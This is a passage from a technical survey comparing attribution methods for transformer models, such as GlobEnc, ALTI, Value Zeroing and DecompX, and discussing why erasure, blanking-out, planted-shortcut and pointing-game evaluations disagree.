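UNPACK limits how much the shares of credit can grow when contributions nearly cancel. Ordinary proportional sharing divides each contribution by their total, so contributions of 3 and −1 get 1.5 and −0.5 of the credit, and this growth can compound over many layers. UNPACK divides by at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, here 3.2, so the shares become 0.94 and −0.31. This makes the scores more stable, but in this example the step passes on only 63 per cent of the credit. UNPACK also drops biases.

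Chen and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 300 sentences by setting token embeddings to zero and measuring the gap between removing the least and the most relevant tokens first. UNPACK scored 0.085, AttnLRP 0.066 and LRP with frozen attention 0.049. Information Flow Routes, an older method with no negative scores, reached 0.084, so UNPACK's main advantage is the detail it gives about routes through the model. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the strength of a component's links correlated with how much cutting them harmed the model's predictions, with rank correlations within layers between 0.72 and 0.96.

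### Which steps carry over to encoders

The rules for residual connections, normalisation and gates work on one position at a time, so they apply to ModernBERT without change. The attention split only needs to include later positions as well as earlier ones. For a classifier, the contributions then pass through the classification layers, as in DecompX, instead of being multiplied by an unembedding vector.

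Two of these methods are harder to apply to the original BERT, which uses post-norm layers. Arras and colleagues adapted ALTI-Logit to Llama but not to BERT, because post-norm layers would have required a substantial redesign of the method. Chen and colleagues say that UNPACK needs a different decomposition for post-norm models. ModernBERT's normalisation suits UNPACK, but its gated neurons don't, because UNPACK assumes that each neuron has one input signal. The UNPACK tests used only models without gates.

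A backward method is better suited to long texts. At ModernBERT's full length of 8,192 tokens, storing a contribution vector for every pair of positions would take about 206 gigabytes per layer at 32 bits per number. In two thirds of the layers, attention is limited to a 128-token window, so direct contributions from outside the window are zero. This reduces the computation in those layers, but the remaining layers connect every pair of tokens. ModernBERT also encodes position by rotation, which receives no attribution when the attention weights are frozen.

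The accuracy of these methods on decoders may not carry over to encoders, because the best method varied between model families in tests by Arras and colleagues. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared attributions on BERT and ModernBERT, but it used gradients and methods that perturb the input, which do not split the vectors inside a layer.

### Vision encoders

Vision encoders such as ViT usually have pre-norm layers. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, found that DecompX gave noisy maps when it started from the first layers. They instead added up separate maps from the input to each layer in the second half of the model, which beat ordinary DecompX by a wide margin. The sum treats each late vector as if it still represented its original patch, so it improves the scores by not tracing the mixing in the first half. Later in 2024, Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad,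 which freezes attention weights, normalisation divisors and activation slopes. In a deletion test on ViT-B, averaged over four datasets (higher is better), gradient times input with these rules scored 38.1, close to the 37.4 of DecompX without biases, as expected because the two methods are nearly equivalent. Adding up such scores from every layer, with the biases included, gave 62.8, so combining the layers mattered more than the frozen rules alone. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) studies models that generate text about images. It computes token-to-token attributions from one set of stored model states, then replaces the image or the prompt in extra forward passes to estimate how much each contributed overall.

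## How the methods are tested and why the tests disagree

Four papers have tested GlobEnc, with different results. Modarressi and colleagues, who proposed it, found that its scores had a correlation of 0.77 with gradient saliency on SST-2. In erasure tests by Ferrando and colleagues, GlobEnc did much worse than ALTI and somewhat worse than integrated gradients. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* found practically no correlation between GlobEnc's scores and the effect of blanking out single words. GlobEnc also did worse than ALTI in the erasure tests that Modarressi and colleagues ran for DecompX. Some of these results are compatible, because gradient saliency, which GlobEnc matches closely, does only moderately well in erasure tests.

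### Deleting the highest-ranked words

Ferrando and colleagues compared ALTI with rollout, GlobEnc and several gradient methods on four tasks. Three were sentiment classification tasks, using short sentences from SST-2 and longer reviews from IMDB (films) and Yelp (businesses). In the fourth, BERT predicted whether a masked verb in a Wikipedia sentence was singular or plural. As the explanation, they used the [CLS] row of the rolled-out map for sentiment and the [MASK] row for verbs.

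The researchers deleted the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability. The table gives the comprehensiveness scores for BERT (higher is better). Both gradient methods use the length of each token's vector:

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDB | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
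| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.081 | 0.197 | 0.279 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

ALTI also came first on sufficiency, apart from a tie with one version of integrated gradients on Yelp. It kept its lead on RoBERTa and DistilBERT. On average, its comprehensiveness was 58 per cent better than that of integrated gradients.

GlobEnc scores close to gradient times input, the method it correlates with. It does slightly worse on SST-2 and verb number and slightly better on Yelp and IMDB. The two were also nearly level on SST-2 in the DecompX tests, at 0.307 and 0.310. Methods that rank words similarly should get similar erasure scores, so GlobEnc's high correlation with gradient times input is consistent with its middling erasure scores.

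Erasure tests that measure the drop in one class put unsigned scores at a disadvantage, which partly explains DecompX's large lead over GlobEnc. That disadvantage can't explain ALTI's lead, because every method in this comparison was unsigned. The researchers reduced the gradient vectors to lengths or averages of absolute values, so the experiment doesn't show how ALTI compares with signed gradients.

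The scores also depend on how the drops are averaged. As printed, the formula adds four drops and divides by six, so no method could score above 0.67. GlobEnc's scores of 0.174 here and 0.307 in the DecompX tests are therefore on different scales, so only the order of the methods can be compared.

### Explanations of ten similar models

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether ALTI gives similar explanations for similar models. On SST-2, they fine-tuned ten BERT models that differed only in their random initial weights. For every pair of models, they took the top-ranked quarter of tokens from each model's explanation and measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. In a 20-token sentence, two sets of five that share four tokens have a similarity of 4/6, or 0.67. They also calculated the rank correlation over all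 tokens. By both measures, ALTI's explanations were more alike across models than those of the gradient methods.

The reasoning is that two models that compute the same function should get the same explanation. But the ten models make only mostly the same predictions, and they may base them on different words, in which case faithful explanations would differ too. A method that always ranked longer words first would also be perfectly stable, even though it ignored the model. The result supports ALTI mainly because ALTI also did well in the erasure tests.

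### Blanking out one word at a time

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested whole-model scores on the 2,138 BLiMP sentences held out from fine-tuning. The researchers blanked out one input token at a time and measured how far the probability of the right word fell, counting only the grammatical and the ungrammatical candidate. They combined each method's layer maps by rollout, took the row for [MASK] and calculated its rank correlation with these drops:

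| Score | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Length, attention only | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Length, with the residual | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Length, whole attention block | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing also beat the gradient methods. In "The pictures of some hat [MASK] scaring Marcus", blanking out "pictures" lowered the probability of "were" by 0.99. Value Zeroing gave "pictures" the most weight, while the gradient methods tended to highlight "hat".

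Even the best correlation looks low, but the test itself may be responsible. If one word decides the answer, blanking out any other word changes little, and the order of those small effects is mostly noise. Suppose a method always ranks the deciding word first and orders the other $n-1$ words at random. Its expected correlation is

$$\frac{3}{n+1}$$

For eight words, this is 0.33. A figure of 0.31 could therefore come from a method that almost always finds the most influential word, or from one that often misses it but orders the rest well. Reporting how often each method ranked that word first would distinguish the two.

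Adding the residual connection to vector lengths raised their correlation with gradients from 0.44 to 0.73 in GlobEnc's test on SST-2, but here it lowers their correlation with blanking out from 0.19 to 0.03. The experiments differ in the task, the measure they compare against and the position whose row they use, and any of these could explain the opposite effects. GlobEnc's failure on BLiMP is harder to reconcile with its other results than its erasure scores are.

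### The dispute over Value Zeroing

In the appendix to the DecompX paper, Modarressi and colleagues report that Value Zeroing did poorly as a whole-model method for RoBERTa on SST-2 and MNLI. They masked the highest-ranked tokens together, in increasing numbers. They attribute the earlier favourable result to removing one word at a time, which misses words that have the same effect on the prediction. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either adjective alone may leave the prediction unchanged, so both would appear unimportant.

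This objection is weaker for BLiMP, whose sentences are meant to contain a single deciding word, but it still applies to the sentences that contain more than one. In "Many teenagers were helping [MASK]", the words "many" and "were" also show that the answer is plural, so blanking out "teenagers" alone may have little effect.

It also doesn't explain why Value Zeroing did badly on RoBERTa. Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge that the set-ups differ, since they used fine-tuned classifiers, whereas the BLiMP models filled in a missing word. They also object to combining the layers by rollout, which may matter more. Value Zeroing leaves the residual connection out of its layer maps. Unless the user adds a term for it, the product of those maps doesn't account for information that stays at a position without passing through attention. Leaving it out is sensible for describing what one layer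 moves but risky over twelve layers. Applying both tests to the same model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the evaluation.

### Gradients as the yardstick

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* questions whether gradients are a reliable standard for comparison, because different gradient methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from SST-2 in which four methods explain the same BERT prediction. The token "eastwood" gets the highest score from the length of the gradient, the lowest from signed gradient times input and from LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients. GlobEnc's 0.77 could have been quite different with another gradient score as the reference.

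The rank correlation also gives the most important word no special weight. If an attribution ranked the top word of an eight-token review fourth and left the others in order, the correlation would still be 0.86. Someone looking for the word behind a prediction would consider that misranking a serious error.

### Texts unlike those in training

Erasure tests don't depend on gradients, but they measure the model's behaviour on damaged texts. A probability can fall because the model lost the evidence it was using or because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this concern in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that an attribution predict the effects of an intervention to within a set tolerance and that the model's training have covered the kind of altered input the intervention produces.

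Masking meets the second condition better than deletion does, because BERT saw masked text in pre-training. But pre-training selected only 15 per cent of tokens, and tests often mask far more. Bastings and colleagues add that fine-tuning doesn't use [MASK] at all, though it does give the token for unknown words some training. The choice of replacement token affects LIME, which learns its scores from altered texts. In one of their experiments on SST-2, LIME found 88 per cent of the important tokens when it replaced words with the unknown token and 62 per cent when it used [MASK].

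The choice between deleting and masking tokens matters less for the ranking of GlobEnc and ALTI. Ferrando and colleagues deleted tokens, while the DecompX tests masked them. On SST-2, the only dataset they share, both found ALTI ahead of integrated gradients, followed by gradient times input and GlobEnc. ALTI fell behind integrated gradients only on MNLI and QNLI, which Ferrando and colleagues didn't use, so the change probably comes from the tasks. MNLI and QNLI each pair two texts, and a score that isn't specific to a class, like ALTI's, may be less useful when the same words can support different answers.

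The choice of what replaces removed pixels can reverse a ranking of explanations. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested explanations of image models that detect faults in semiconductor wafers. They removed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured the area under the curve of the model's score as pixels were removed, where lower is better. When they set the removed pixels to zero, a vision transformer explained by rollout scored 0.211, and three other models explained by Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they blurred the pixels instead, the order reversed. Because the vision transformer and the other models were explained by different methods, the experiment compares combinations of model and method. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score belongs to the combination of model, explanation method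 and type of removal.

Erasure tests may also favour methods that are themselves based on erasure. Ferrando and colleagues cite research that found this bias in comprehensiveness and sufficiency and attributed it to the unnatural inputs. LIME and erasure tests both measure how the model responds to texts with missing words, so LIME can predict a test's result even if those responses are a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary text.

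### Planting the right answer

Tests with a known cue word don't rely on damaged text to judge explanations, but they assume that the model uses the cue. High accuracy makes this likely but doesn't prove it, as the example of "many" and "were" shows. Bastings and colleagues solve this problem by training the model to depend on tokens they choose.

They begin with an ordinary dataset and add new tokens, such as #0 and #1, that appear nowhere else. They insert these into copies of real texts and label the copies according to a fixed rule, called a shortcut. The new examples make the dataset 20 per cent larger. The experiment uses three rules:

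- A single token gives the label. #0 means class 0, and #1 means class 1.
- A token gives the label only if another special token is also present.
- The order of two tokens gives the label. #0 before #1 means class 0, and the reverse means class 1.

For the two-token rules, some ordinary texts also receive just one of the tokens and keep their original labels, so the model can't rely on that token by itself.

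They then train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data, and test both on texts that all contain a shortcut. The BERT model trained on the mixed data was right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, which shows that it learned the rule. The one trained on the original data was right 50 per cent of the time, the level of guessing, which shows that the rest of the text doesn't reveal the label. Both models did about equally well on ordinary texts, so the shortcut hadn't replaced normal classification.

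The score for an explanation is its precision, the share of the $k$ highest-ranked tokens that belong to a shortcut of $k$ tokens. If a method ranks one token of a pair first and the other tenth, its precision is 0.5. These are the results for BERT on SST-2:

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average of elements | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
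| Gradient times input, signed | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, unknown token | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn each vector into one number. Gradient length also did well on IMDB and on a dataset of toxic comments, and its lowest precision anywhere was 0.87. But the results depend on the model. In a recurrent network, gradient length found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts, while signed gradient times input found every single-token shortcut.

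This test favours unsigned scores. Precision requires all the shortcut's tokens to rank near the top, so a signed method loses precision if it gives one token of a pair a negative score. But the sign can't be the main problem for gradient times input, because that method also misses most single tokens.

The ranking differs sharply from that in erasure tests, where the length of the gradient did much worse than ALTI (0.204 against 0.317 on SST-2). Finding one or two tokens that determine the answer is a different problem from ordering many words that each contribute a little. The planted test has the more secure ground truth, but it covers only simple rules about words and can't show whether a method ranks the remaining words correctly. Bastings and colleagues also used only one trained model for each result.

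Bastings and colleagues tested none of the methods that split whole layers, but there is some indirect reason to expect GlobEnc to do well. GlobEnc was evaluated by its correlation with the length of gradient times input. Bastings and colleagues didn't test that score, but in the erasure tests it got nearly the same result as the length of the gradient (0.199 and 0.204 on SST-2). GlobEnc may therefore agree with the kind of gradient score that is good at finding shortcuts. A correlation over all tokens doesn't guarantee that GlobEnc would rank the shortcut first, so it would be worth running the experiment on GlobEnc itself, along with ALTI, Value Zeroing and DecompX.

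### Tests on encoders since 2025

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful recent test of DecompX. It compares DecompX on BERT with other methods that give signed scores, including LIME, a sampling estimate of Shapley values and a version of integrated gradients that changes one word at a time. The datasets are AG News (news topics), IMDB and HateXplain. The paper measures comprehensiveness by masking 10 to 90 per cent of the tokens.

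They also introduced a test that removes nothing. The *sequence pointing game* joins passages from different classes, such as a positive and a negative review, and asks for an explanation of each class. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the passage belonging to that class. The results are percentages, and higher is better throughout:

| Method | AG News, masking | AG News, pointing | IMDB, masking | IMDB, pointing | HateXplain, masking | HateXplain, pointing |
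|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 24.4 | 50.0 | 26.8 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 50.0 |
| Gradient times input | 15.3 | 45.4 | 18.3 | 49.4 | 19.2 | 47.2 |
| Integrated gradients, word by word | 27.0 | 64.8 | 29.3 | 59.1 | 37.3 | 66.4 |
| DecompX | 52.2 | 84.5 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 44.9 | 66.8 |
| Shapley sampling | 44.0 | 82.9 | 58.3 | 71.3 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
| LIME | 45.0 | 80.3 | 51.5 | 60.2 | 22.6 | 57.6 |

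DecompX beats integrated gradients in every column, and by a wide margin in the masking tests on AG News and IMDB. Being the only method with signed scores doesn't explain this lead, though it could have explained DecompX's original lead over gradient methods. Shapley sampling does about as well as DecompX overall, and better on the IMDB pointing game, but it has to run the model on many altered versions of each text.

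Attention gets exactly 50 because it gives the same map for both classes. If 70 per cent of the map falls on the positive passage, attention scores 70 for "positive" and 30 for "negative", which average 50. GlobEnc, ALTI and Value Zeroing would score 50 for the same reason, so the pointing game can't distinguish a good unsigned map from a random one. The game also depends on the sizes of the scores, not only their order. A method that spreads many small positive scores over the wrong passage does worse than one that gives those tokens zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns more generally that the scale and density of attribution scores can affect such evaluations.

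Wang and colleagues built the tests to evaluate a modified BERT. They trained it without biases or an activation function in the classifier so that its own computation would provide an explanation. That explanation scored 64.2 for masking on AG News, above DecompX's 52.2 on ordinary BERT. But the model also affects the score. Plain attention scored 33.5 on the modified BERT, up from 24.4 on ordinary BERT.

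Other recent encoder studies provide less evidence about the whole-layer methods. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) ran erasure tests on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa with rollout as one of its baselines. *Explanation Bias is a Product* trained ModernBERT and an older BERT-based classifier on artificial sequences of full stops and commas, then recorded which positions and which mark each method tended to rank first. Such a test could reveal a bias in GlobEnc or ALTI toward certain positions or punctuation marks that ordinary reviews would hide, although it would still have to separate the method's bias from the model's.

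### The methods compared

The table lists the methods' properties and their results on text encoders, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Of these methods, only AttnLRP credits a token for changing the attention weights.

| Method | Parts covered | Signed | Specific to a class | Cost | Main test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Attention weights and a fixed residual | No | No | One forward pass | Good on a small verb-number model, poor in erasure tests on BERT |
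| GlobEnc | Whole layer except the feed-forward output | No | No | One forward pass, with $n^2$ vectors per layer | Agrees with gradients, middling in erasure tests, no correlation with blanking out words on BLiMP |
| ALTI | Attention block | No | No | One forward pass, with $n^2$ vectors per layer | Best in its own erasure tests, ahead of GlobEnc in DecompX's, stable across ten BERT models |
| Value Zeroing | Whole layer | No | No | About $n$ extra forward passes | Best match with blanking out words on BLiMP, poor on RoBERTa classifiers |
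| DecompX | All layers and the classifier | Yes | Yes | One pass that carries $n^2$ vectors through every layer | Best in its own erasure tests, first or close to it in most masking and pointing tests by Wang and colleagues, less good on SNLI |
| LRP with frozen attention | All layers and the classifier | Yes | Yes | One forward and one backward pass | Better than plain gradients in restoring and pruning tests, closer than AttnLRP to the effect of masking single words on SST |
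| AttnLRP | All layers and the classifier, including queries and keys | Yes | Yes | One forward and one backward pass | Better than frozen attention at finding a verb's subject in BERT |
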